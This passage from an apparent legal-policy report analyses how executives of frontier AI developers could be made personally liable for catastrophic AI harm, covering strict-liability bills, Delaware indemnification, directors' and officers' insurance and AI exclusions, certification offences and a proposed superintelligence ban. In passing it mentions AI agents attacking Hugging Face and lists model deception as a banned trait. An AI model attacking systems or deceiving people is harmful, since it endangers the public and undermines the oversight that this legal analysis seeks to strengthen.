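*Bestfoods* also gives parent companies a reason not to supervise a subsidiary's dangerous work. A parent that sends its own experts to supervise may become liable for the work, but it is usually not liable if it pays no attention. A technology company that owned an AI laboratory might therefore prefer not to check the laboratory's safety tests.

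Florida's complaint avoids this problem by accusing OpenAI's parent of its own wrongdoing. The state alleges that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the group, sets the group's safety mission and publishes the policies its models must follow. If that makes the Foundation a participant, the state will not have to pierce the corporate veil to hold it liable.

### A bill that starts from the executive's authority

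The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July in Tsalidis's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would let victims skip most of these questions because it imposes strict liability. To recover damages from an executive, they would have to prove that a model caused a catastrophe and that the executive fell within the bill's definition of a "frontier AI developer".

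The definition covers whoever conducted or directed a training run above a set size and develops or controls a frontier model. It also covers any person that "directly or indirectly controls" such a developer through day-to-day managerial authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. Passive investors and board members without that authority are exempt.

The bill does not define "person", and the term may not include human beings, because lawyers often use this kind of wording about control to describe parent companies and subsidiaries. But the Future of Life Institute specifically exempts an "individual member of a governing body" who has no managerial authority, and there would be little need for that exemption if individuals were never covered. If individuals are covered, the bill would apply roughly as follows.

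| Person | Strictly liable? |
|---|---|
| Chief executive who runs the company and decides on releases | Yes |
| Founder with most of the votes but no part in daily management | Probably not |
| Chair of the board who personally approves every release | Uncertain, because this may not count as day-to-day authority |
| Outside director who votes for a faster schedule | No |
| Head of testing who cannot stop a release | Uncertain, because this person has authority over evaluation but does not control the company |
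| Parent company whose managers direct the training | Yes |
| Investment fund that only supplies money | No |

The definition also includes any person that a developer *controls* through the same managerial authority. Its drafters presumably meant subsidiaries, but a company controls its engineers in this way too, so a literal reading could make every engineer strictly liable for a catastrophe. A court would probably reject that reading, but a legislature could remove the doubt by naming the positions it wanted to cover.

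The liability would be joint and several, so victims could demand the full amount from any one developer, which could then try to recover a share from the others. After the 500 deaths in the hypothetical case, the chief executive could owe the whole $5 billion, however careful the company had been. The bill also adds together deaths caused by a developer's models over 12 months. If a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people caused 100 separate deaths in a year, the developer's chief executive could be strictly liable for all of them.

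Strict liability can give executives too little reason to take care, because they could never pay the full damages from a catastrophe. Suppose a chief executive has $50 million and would lose all of it if held liable for a disaster. Precautions would cut the risk of disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but reduce the executive's bonus by $700,000. Under strict liability, the precautions lower the executive's expected loss by only $500,000 (1 per cent of $50 million), so they aren't worth taking. Under a negligence rule, an executive who took them would owe nothing even if disaster struck. They would then remove the whole 2 per cent risk of losing $50 million, an expected saving of $1 million, and the executive would take them. Shavell made this point about companies with too few assets, and it applies even more strongly to individuals.

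The bill would keep existing negligence claims, but that would not restore the stronger incentive, because a careful executive would still be strictly liable. The bill could avoid this problem by making the company strictly liable and its executives liable only for gross negligence, as Aguirre proposed.

The bill also does little to stop someone else from paying the executive's damages. It cancels any contract requiring "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to cover a developer's liability. This would prevent a developer from passing its losses to the businesses that use its models, a common practice according to the bill's findings. But the company is itself a frontier AI developer, so its promise to pay its chief executive's damages would remain valid. An insurer is not a developer, so a court reading the ban literally might cancel the insurance policy. Victims would then lose a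 source of money, while the company would still protect the executive.

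## Whether indemnification and insurance blunt the deterrent

The threat of losing a fortune deters executives only if they expect to lose it. Suppose the chief executive in the hypothetical case has $50 million. After the 500 deaths, the families sue the chief executive, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and a prosecutor files charges. The company will usually pay for the lawyers, and the company and its insurers may pay most of the other costs.

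### Legal fees

Defending three such cases can cost millions of dollars before any court reaches a verdict. Delaware law lets the company pay the bills as they arrive, which lawyers call advancement. The executive must first promise to repay the money if they are later found not to be entitled to it, as the timeshare company HGV explains in a securities filing. Companies seldom ask for security, so they may recover little if the case has ruined the executive financially.

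Delaware law permits advancement, the payment of an executive's legal costs before a case ends, but does not require it. *Indemnification and Advancement Provisions* (Tumas, Walsh and Filliben, 1992) notes that a company can also protect its leaders through its charter, bylaws or contracts. Many companies use these to make advancement mandatory, and some later regret it. After prosecutors indicted Don Blankenship, Massey Energy's former chief executive, in 2014, the company that had taken over Massey stopped paying his lawyers. It argued that he had lied when he stated in writing that he had no reason to think his conduct was unlawful. The Delaware Court of Chancery ordered it to resume paying because a right to advancement does not depend on whether the executive will eventually win.

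This protection also helps innocent people. In the mid-2000s federal prosecutors pressed the accounting firm KPMG to stop paying the legal fees of former partners and employees whom they had charged over tax shelters. A judge dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because the government had interfered with their right to a lawyer, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2008. An innocent engineer with no one to pay for a defence might plead guilty to a minor offence just to end the case.

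An executive who wins does not have to repay anything. Section 145(c) of Delaware's corporation law requires the company to indemnify directors and officers who succeed "on the merits or otherwise", according to the blog Delaware Litigation. This includes an executive who wins because the prosecutor filed too late. Delaware courts apply the rule to each charge separately, so someone convicted on one count and acquitted on two can claim the cost of defending against those two.

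### What the company can pay after a defeat

If the chief executive loses to the families or the prosecutor, section 145(a) of the Delaware Code still allows the company to pay, provided the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful.

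The conditions for civil cases mainly concern loyalty to the company, and they do little to protect the public. The chief executive released the product early because a competitor might otherwise have taken the market. Someone who honestly thought this would benefit the company could argue that they met the conditions, even though they risked 500 lives.

Under the statute, a conviction alone does not create a presumption of bad faith. John Park might have qualified for indemnification, because the jury convicted him over rodents in his company's warehouse without proof that he intended any wrong. Blankenship would have had much more trouble, because the jury found that he had conspired to break safety rules wilfully.

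The shareholders, independent lawyers or directors who are not parties to the case decide whether to indemnify an executive who is still in office. If a founder dominates the board, those directors may be generous.

In the shareholders' suit, the company can generally pay only the executive's legal costs. English law is stricter in that the Companies Act 2006 bars a company from indemnifying a director for a criminal fine, a regulator's penalty or the cost of defending a prosecution that ends in conviction.

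These Delaware rules apply to at least one frontier developer, Anthropic, whose *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a Delaware public benefit corporation. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts attached to the filing include one on indemnification. Such contracts usually promise to pay directors and senior executives as much as Delaware law allows.

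Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the filing also discloses "uncapped indemnities". Technology companies often give these to customers, so the phrase is not evidence that Anthropic would pay any judgment against its chief executive.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI. This duty adds less to their personal liability than it might seem to. Unless the company's charter sets a stricter rule, section 365 of Delaware's corporation law says that a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not, for that reason alone, acted in bad faith for the purposes of indemnification or exculpation.

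### Claims that the charter blocks

An exculpation clause protects a director or officer at an earlier stage than indemnification or insurance, by removing the claim for damages. Delaware began allowing these clauses after its supreme court held the directors of Trans Union liable in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The court found them grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting.

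Insurance for directors was already becoming scarce and expensive. In May 1986 the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton sent his clients a draft amendment to Delaware's law. He predicted in *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* (1986) that it would go "a long way toward solving" the insurance problem. The legislature added section 102(b)(7) that year, and most large Delaware companies then put exculpation clauses in their charters.

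Since August 2022 the section has also allowed companies to protect their most senior officers, including the chief executive and the heads of finance and legal affairs. The protection applies only when shareholders sue over their own losses, for example because executives carelessly misinformed them about a merger. The chief executive in the hypothetical case would therefore still face the suit brought on the company's behalf. Sitting on the board would not change this, because approving a product release is an executive's job and the clause protects directors only for what they do as directors.

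### How executives' insurance works

A directors' and officers' policy usually has three parts:

- Side A pays directors and executives directly when the company cannot indemnify them, either because the law forbids it or because the company has run out of money.
- Side B reimburses the company for what it has paid on their behalf.
- Side C covers the company's own liability, which for a public company usually means claims that it misled investors.

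All three kinds of cover normally share one limit, and legal fees count towards it. If a company has $150 million of cover and ten executives each spend $5 million on lawyers, $100 million is left for everything else. Most policies pay Side A claims first, and many companies buy extra cover that only individuals can use. Both protections matter most after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company, because its promise to indemnify executives is then worth very little.

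The directors' and officers' policy probably wouldn't cover the families' suit, because insurers design this kind of policy for financial losses and most exclude claims for physical injury and property damage. The company's general liability policy would be more likely to cover it, because such policies usually insure officers while they are doing their jobs. The shareholders' suit over the same 500 deaths is for financial loss, so the directors' and officers' policy could cover it, depending on the exact wording.

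The conduct exclusion in an executive's liability policy typically removes cover for deliberate fraud, deliberate crime and profits the executive had no right to. In many policies, it applies only after a judgment that the executive can no longer appeal, made in the underlying case rather than in a separate dispute with the insurer. Without these conditions, an insurer could stop paying for a defence as soon as someone made a serious accusation.

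The final judgment requirement gives both sides a strong reason to settle. Suppose the shareholders claim $1 billion and have excellent evidence that the chief executive knowingly broke a safety law. If they prove it at trial and the judgment survives every appeal, the insurer owes nothing, and they can collect at most the executive's $50 million. If they settle, they can collect up to the policy's $150 million. Even shareholders certain to win would do better by settling, and the executive would keep the $50 million.

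The insurer would do better if the case went to trial, but it usually cannot force one. If it unreasonably refuses to pay for a settlement within the policy limit, a court may later make it pay more.

A dispute involving Dole, the fruit company, shows that insurance can cover even executives' fraud. In 2015 a Delaware judge found after a trial that the chief executive, David Murdock, and another senior executive had committed fraud when Murdock bought out the other shareholders, and held them liable for $148 million. The case settled before that ruling became a final judgment. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court held that an insurer could not rely on its fraud exclusion, and that Delaware's public policy does not forbid insurance against fraud.

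Delaware has long allowed companies to insure against liabilities they cannot indemnify. PropertyCasualty360's *Sample Delaware Indemnification Provision* (2008) includes the same power in a model bylaw. Side A coverage is therefore most useful in shareholders' suits, the one kind of case in which the company cannot pay the damages.

In principle, insurance can cancel the incentive that a negligence rule gives an executive. In the earlier example, a 2 per cent risk of losing $50 million made it worth giving up a $700,000 bonus to take precautions. If insurance paid all but $5 million of that loss, the executive's expected cost of skipping the precautions would fall from $1 million to $100,000, and the executive would do better to keep the bonus. Because the company pays the premium, an increase would hardly affect the executive.

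### What nobody else can pay

The table shows who can lawfully bear each cost in a typical American case.

| Cost to the executive | Can a Delaware company pay it? | Can an insurer pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees | Yes, usually in advance | Yes, until a final judgment triggers the conduct exclusion |
| Settlement with victims | Yes, if the executive acted in good faith | Yes, if the policy covers that kind of harm |
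| Judgment for victims | Yes, if the executive acted in good faith | Yes, unless the judgment establishes deliberate wrongdoing |
| Settlement or judgment in a suit on the company's behalf | Generally no | Yes, unless a final judgment establishes deliberate wrongdoing |
| Punitive damages | Only with good faith, which is hard to show after such an award | Depends on the state: Delaware allows it and California does not |
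| Regulator's penalty | Sometimes, unless a statute or settlement forbids it | Rarely, because most policies exclude penalties |
| Criminal fine | Only if the executive also had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful | Rarely, because most policies exclude fines |
| Prison | No | No |

California restricts insurance more than Delaware does. Section 533 of its Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for a loss the insured caused by a "wilful act". Courts have interpreted this to mean deliberately harmful conduct, so even gross negligence remains insurable. A chief executive who accepted a 2 per cent risk while hoping that nothing would go wrong probably did not act wilfully in this sense.

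Another section of the code, 533.5, bars insurance for fines, penalties and restitution in criminal cases and in unfair competition cases brought by public prosecutors. If California added an executive as a defendant in its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, no insurer could cover that executive for the penalties the state seeks.

Some countries forbid insurance against particular fines. New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 makes an insurance policy void to the extent that it covers fines under the Act, so no insurer could lawfully pay the NZ$130,000 fine of Tony Gibson, the former ports chief. Australian states including New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia have similar bans for workplace safety penalties. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority forbids the firms it regulates from insuring anyone against its penalties and from paying penalties it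 imposes on their staff. When regulators fined Jes Staley of Barclays £642,000, he therefore had to pay it himself.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, normally makes people who settle with it promise not to recover their penalties from an insurer or anyone else. But even a penalty that executives must pay themselves can be small relative to their wealth. Dennis Muilenburg agreed to a $1 million settlement after leaving Boeing with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million.

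These bans generally leave legal fees and compensation to victims insurable. A board can still pay an executive more in advance for bearing a risk that nobody will insure, as the company did for its worker in Polinsky and Shavell's example.

### How often people pay from their own pockets

Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, looked for American cases in which outside directors of public companies (board members who do not work for the company) had paid damages or legal fees themselves. They found only 13, although investors had filed thousands of suits between 1980 and 2005.

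After enormous frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, former directors paid plaintiffs out of their own money. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million in total, while insurers paid $155 million. Twelve WorldCom directors paid about $25 million. The public pension fund leading the WorldCom suit had insisted that the directors pay personally, to deter others. Most plaintiffs, however, want the largest payment, which usually comes from an insurer.

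The study is strong evidence that outside directors rarely pay. Chief executives are more exposed because they know more about what went wrong, and prosecutors and regulators are more likely to pursue them. Even so, Klausner and other colleagues later found that executives contributed to only a small share of settlements in investors' class actions.

Black and colleagues also explained that directors are most likely to pay when the company is insolvent, the damages are much larger than the insurance, and the evidence of fault is strong enough that plaintiffs will risk a trial. These conditions were rare among the companies they studied, but a catastrophe could easily create the first two. Executives may therefore be more likely to pay after a disaster that bankrupted a frontier developer than past lawsuits suggest.

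Boeing's directors paid nothing towards the $237.5 million settlement of claims that they had failed to oversee safety, because insurers covered all of it. The settlement was very large for a case of this kind, but it recovered only about 1 per cent of Boeing's costs from the 737 MAX crashes and grounding, which the company had by then put at more than $20 billion. After the lawyers took their share, the money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

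Because of the suit, Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and to give employees an ombudsman for concerns about safety work. A public ruling also described the directors' failures in detail. That may be a real penalty for someone who values their reputation, and insurance cannot remove it.

### Whether insurers make executives more careful

Insurance need not weaken deterrence if the insurer checks its customers' conduct, as engineers from the American nuclear insurance pool do at power plants. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed more than 100 people who sold or bought directors' and officers' policies, or handled claims under them, to find out whether these insurers do anything similar.

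Before selling a liability policy, underwriters met the company's managers, tried to judge their character and the company's culture, and charged more if they were worried. But the higher premium was too small a part of a large company's costs to have much influence. After selling the policy, insurers did very little to monitor the company or make it change. An insurer that interfered could easily lose the customer to a rival, and the managers who choose the policy have little wish to buy supervision for themselves.

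Baker and Griffith proposed that companies disclose what they pay for this insurance, so that investors could learn which managers insurers distrust. They also suggested making companies bear part of each settlement, which would give shareholders a reason to watch their managers but would not take money from the managers themselves.

These interviews are good evidence about how the insurance market worked before 2010 but weaker evidence about how executives behave, which other researchers have tried to measure. In a study of Canadian companies, Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou (2011) found that companies with more directors' and officers' cover saw their share prices fare worse when they announced a takeover, apparently because they paid too much and gained too little.

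That result could mean that insured managers took less care, or that managers who planned risky deals bought more insurance because they expected lawsuits. The researchers used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but such methods can rarely remove it completely.

Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust (2014) studied Nevada, which sharply reduced the liability of directors and officers in 2001. They found that companies incorporated there later performed worse than similar companies elsewhere. This is somewhat better evidence, because the legislature changed the law for all of these companies at once. However, Rongli Yuan, Jian Sun and Feng Cao (2016) found that Chinese companies with directors' and officers' insurance were less likely to suffer sudden collapses in their share price, and suggested that insurers and better governance might be the reason.

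On balance, these studies suggest that protecting managers from liability makes them somewhat less careful with shareholders' money, at least in North America. None of them measured safety. A bad takeover soon lowers the value of the executive's own shares, whereas a rare disaster will probably never happen while the executive is in charge. Protection from liability could therefore have a larger effect on catastrophic risk, but nobody has shown that it does.

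### The case for protecting executives

Supporters of indemnification and insurance reply that without them, sensible people would not run dangerous businesses or sit on their boards. A court quoted by Tumas and colleagues called litigation "an occupational hazard for corporate directors". An outside director might earn $300,000 a year from a company that shareholders could sue for billions. Without indemnification or insurance, even a careful person with $10 million of savings would be foolish to accept the job.

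In the mid-1980s, when premiums for directors' liability insurance rose steeply and some insurers stopped selling it, newspapers reported that directors were resigning. These reports are anecdotal, but losing directors is a serious risk for a frontier developer. It may need outside directors who are willing to say no to a founder, and a person of modest means could not afford to take the job uninsured.

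This is a much better argument for insuring outside directors than for insuring the chief executive who makes the decision. A founder with billions of dollars in shares would probably not resign over a gap in insurance. A legislature could allow full cover for outside directors and require executives to bear part of any loss themselves.

Insurance can also compensate people who would otherwise not be paid in full. A policy with a $150 million limit can pay out three times the chief executive's fortune. But the families benefit only if the policy covers physical injury, which directors' and officers' policies usually do not. After a disaster, those policies mostly pay lawyers, investors and the company. The need for compensation is therefore a much stronger argument for general liability insurance than for executive cover.

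### AI exclusions in executives' policies

Some insurers have started to withdraw this protection where AI is involved. In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance. The exclusion removes cover for any claim arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whoever used or developed it. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full wording.

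If the product in the hypothetical case were an AI model, this exclusion would apply to nearly everything that followed its release. It applies to claims that managers had poor AI policies or failed to contain an AI system. It also applies to what they told people about AI, including assessments of its risks, and to violations of AI laws such as the Illinois safety law. It would even apply if a regulator ordered the company to investigate its models. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) warns that such clauses could remove cover for allegations that a board failed to oversee AI risk, which is what shareholders would allege after a catastrophe.

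Berkley defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that, read literally, this definition could include tools that companies have used for years. If a bank used software to detect fraud, its directors might be uninsured in a suit that had little to do with AI.

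It is unclear how common these exclusions are. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that several insurers have introduced absolute exclusions in directors' and officers' policies, and that others may narrow their cover less visibly by changing definitions. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes growing interest across the industry. According to Policyholder Pulse, however, it is uncertain how many insurers will insist on the exclusions rather than just offer them. In related types of insurance, such as cyber cover, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

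Brokers are also pushing back against broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, one of the largest brokers, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available, but it can also steer customers away from insurers whose terms are too harsh.

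Courts might not enforce an absolute exclusion as written, because they interpret exclusions narrowly and are reluctant to let one cancel the cover the customer paid for. Policyholder Pulse argues that the case against enforcement is especially strong for technology companies, because an AI exclusion could remove their main business from the policy. An insurer could reply that a frontier developer with expert brokers and lawyers knew what it was buying. If shareholders also alleged something unrelated to AI, such as false revenue figures, the insurer might still have to pay for part of the defence.

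No frontier developer is publicly known to have an absolute exclusion in its executives' policy. Buying a policy with one would make little sense, since almost any claim against the chief executive of an AI company arises from developing AI. An insurer that feared these claims would be more likely to refuse coverage, offer a low limit or charge a high premium.

Anthropic's filing discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, according to Sellers. Companies routinely give this warning before going public, because listed companies face more investor lawsuits. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of how insurers view AI in particular. The filing is more direct about the company's own liability, warning that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI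 Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

### Who pays when the insurance disappears

If insurers withdrew, the company would in many cases pay instead of the executive. The table shows who would normally bear each cost if an uninsured chief executive had acted in good faith.

| Cost | If the company is solvent | If the company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees | Company | Mostly the executive |
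| Damages owed to the families | Company | Executive, up to everything they own |
| Settlement or judgment in a suit on the company's behalf | Executive | Executive, with creditors receiving the money |

Losing insurance would therefore restore the deterrent mainly in suits brought on the company's behalf. A solvent company would still pay the families, so the executive would have no more reason than before to worry about their claim. Shareholders would bear the cost and might then watch the executive more closely.

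Companies can close even this gap with a captive, an insurer that the company owns. In 2022 Delaware amended section 145 to let companies insure their directors and officers this way, as Fox Rothschild's *DGCL Section 145* notes. A captive can pay a settlement in a shareholder suit that the company could not lawfully pay itself. Fenwick reports that companies are increasingly considering captives to fill the coverage gaps left by AI exclusions.

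The amendment requires a captive's policy to exclude deliberate crimes, deliberate fraud and knowing violations of the law, but only once a final judgment has established them. An executive who settles can therefore keep the protection, as with an ordinary policy. With a captive, however, there is no outside insurer that might have refused to sell the policy.

A rich founder can personally replace directors' and officers' insurance. When Tesla found this insurance too expensive, Elon Musk, its chief executive, agreed to cover the directors himself for a time, up to a total of $100 million. The directors were still protected, but they depended for that protection on the man they were supposed to supervise. If insurers stopped covering AI companies, other founders might make similar offers, which could make their boards less independent.

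Since 2009, if a German public company insures its management board, each manager must bear at least 10 per cent of any loss they cause the company. The company can cap that share, but not below one and a half times the manager's fixed annual salary. Managers may buy their own policies to cover their share, and many do, which removes much of the deterrent effect.

The German minimum would also be too low here. A manager with a fixed salary of $1 million might have to bear only $1.5 million. At a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the expected loss would be $30,000, far less than the $700,000 bonus in the earlier example. To make the precautions worth taking, the executive would have to bear at least $35 million, or 70 per cent of the $50 million fortune. Founders may also draw very small salaries. OpenAI's nonprofit paid Sam Altman about $76,000 in 2023, so a minimum based on that salary would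 have been about $114,000. A rule for frontier developers would need to base the uninsured share on the executive's total wealth or shareholding, and forbid private insurers, captive insurers and the company from covering it.

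## Penalties that do not wait for a disaster

As the earlier release example showed, a penalty imposed only after a rare disaster deters few executives. If the disaster destroyed the courts, nobody could impose it at all. A legislature can avoid both problems by punishing conduct that comes before the disaster, such as lying about a safety test or releasing a product without a licence. If the offence is skipping a specific step, the prosecutor only has to prove that the executive skipped it, whereas a reckless endangerment case requires proof of how dangerous the conduct was.

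### The release decision with a different trigger

In the release example, the chief executive expected to gain $20 million, so a one-in-500 chance of prison would have deterred only someone who valued avoiding prison at more than $10 billion.

Suppose the law instead requires a particular safety test and punishes any executive who skips it. If the authorities catch and punish 30 per cent of violations, the penalty needs to be worth:

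$20 million ÷ 0.3 = about $67 million

This penalty is about $67 million, or 1/150 of $10 billion. The executive in the example has $500 million outside the company, so a court could collect the fine, and prison might be unnecessary. A penalty worth about $670,000 would be enough for the product manager who would earn a $200,000 bonus.

The 30 per cent has to be the chance that a violation is punished, not just detected. If inspectors found 30 per cent of violations but prosecutors lost half of those cases, the necessary penalty would double to $133 million.

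This kind of penalty is also better at deterring overconfident people. A founder might believe that the chance of disaster is 0.02 per cent when it is really 2 per cent. If the founder expects to gain almost $40 million and sees only a one-in-50,000 chance of going to prison, a penalty that waits for the disaster would have to be worth about $2 trillion to be a deterrent. Under the testing rule, a penalty of about $133 million would be enough, because inspectors are as likely to catch an optimist as anyone else.

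### Signing a false certificate

American companies already have a rule of this kind for their accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 906, the chief executive and finance chief of a public company must certify in writing that each periodic financial report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. Anyone who certifies this knowing it is untrue faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, even if no investor loses money. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

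Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the section. His hospital company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud and testified against him, but the jury acquitted him in 2005. Although he had signed the certificates, prosecutors still had to prove that he knew the figures were false.

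Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since. They can usually charge the underlying fraud, which carries a similar sentence, so the certificate adds little to their case. A similar certificate could matter more for AI safety, where there is often no underlying crime to charge.

Research on whether certification made accounts more honest is inconclusive. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the leaders of nearly a thousand large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found that share prices did not react noticeably when executives signed or failed to sign, whereas Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that bank holding companies' shares rose. Share prices reflect what investors believed, so both studies offer only indirect evidence of what executives did.

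Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies increasingly used accounting adjustments to flatter their profits until 2002, then used them less. But companies also began to flatter profits in other ways, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods can damage the business, but the resulting accounts are accurate, so an executive can certify them without fear. The certification requirement arrived at the same time as the rest of the Act and the publicity about Enron, so nobody can attribute either change to certification alone.

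A safety certificate could require the chief executive to state that the company has finished the tests it promised and told the regulator about every serious risk those tests revealed. The chief executive in the hypothetical case would then have to wait three months, sign a false certificate or disclose the memo. Signing falsely would be a crime on the day of the release, and the memo would prove that the executive knew the truth. But an executive who disclosed the unfinished tests and the 2 per cent risk could still release the product unless somebody had the power to stop it.

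A law of this kind also needs to prevent executives from deliberately staying ignorant so that they can sign honestly. Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes the signers certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention and have checked whether those controls work.

### Withholding information from a regulator

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 punishes managers for withholding information from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it. Ofcom can demand information from an online service and require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company commits an offence by failing to answer, the named manager is guilty too unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Lying to Ofcom or destroying evidence is also an offence, and the most serious information offences carry up to two years in prison.

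Like the Senior Managers Regime for British banks, the Act has the advantage that the named manager cannot blame a committee. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the missing information would have revealed any danger. In the hypothetical case, a regulator could ask for every internal estimate of the chance that a new product would kill someone. A manager who held back the memo could go to prison even if the product turned out to be safe.

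Parliament added a second offence after nearly 50 Conservative MPs threatened to rebel. If a company fails without a reasonable excuse to take steps Ofcom has ordered to protect children, managers who agreed to the failure or caused it through neglect can also face up to two years in prison. Because Ofcom sets the standard in advance, hindsight is less of a problem.

How well such threats work depends on whether the regulator can enforce them. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. A frontier developer with offices and staff in London would find it much harder to ignore Ofcom.

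### Building something forbidden

The most severe proposal for AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

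The bill would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

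*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban would immediately stop work on systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Individuals who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business. A company would lose no more through dissolution than through bankruptcy, but it would be much more likely to face dissolution, because doing the forbidden work would trigger it even without a catastrophe.

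Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law is harsher on someone who builds an atomic weapon without permission, who faces at least 25 years, although helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme carries up to 20. The comparison is a good argument for punishing people who make something very dangerous before anyone uses it. But a developer may find out only after training a model that it can deceive people, whereas someone assembling a bomb knows what it is.

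Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An executive who approved a training run could be guilty if they knew of a substantial risk that the model would have a forbidden trait.

Reason also objects that the ban would cover systems already in use, citing the sponsors' own statement in their announcement that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits. The sponsors need to change the definition if they want to stop only future systems, and calling the bill a ban on superintelligence is misleading if they want to stop current ones too.

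The wording would also be open to challenge in court, because American judges can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. The bill describes a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lawyers for an executive facing 20 years in prison would argue that nobody can know which traits those are. The list of six helps, but people can still disagree about when a model "greatly" accelerates research.

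The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to make companies keep their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their technology outpaced their safeguards. A narrower law could punish executives who knowingly broke such a pledge. That offense would be much easier to define, but companies might stop making pledges.

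The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, rejects bans altogether. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), it describes current AI systems as powerful tools rather than autonomous threats, and favors incident monitoring and audits. That description looks much less convincing since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Favoring audits is easier to defend, and audits are compatible with personal penalties, because a legislature could make it a crime to deceive the auditor.

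The bill has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, limited to AI that designs and builds better AI. A British MP, Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill for a similar ban with possible prison sentences, but Pinsent Masons notes that bills introduced without the government's backing very rarely become law.

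### Losing the right to run a company

A ban from office costs the state far less than imprisonment and still prevents the executive from making the same decision again. British courts can disqualify unfit directors for two to 15 years, and about a thousand people a year receive a ban, mostly after their companies have failed. Breaking the ban is a crime and can make the person liable for the company's debts.

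Courts can sometimes ban directors without a conviction or even proof that they knew about the wrongdoing. If a company breaks British competition law, a court can disqualify a director who did not know about the breach but ought to have known. Under a similar rule for AI, a court would not need proof of a crime to remove a chief executive who allowed a model to be released before its required tests.

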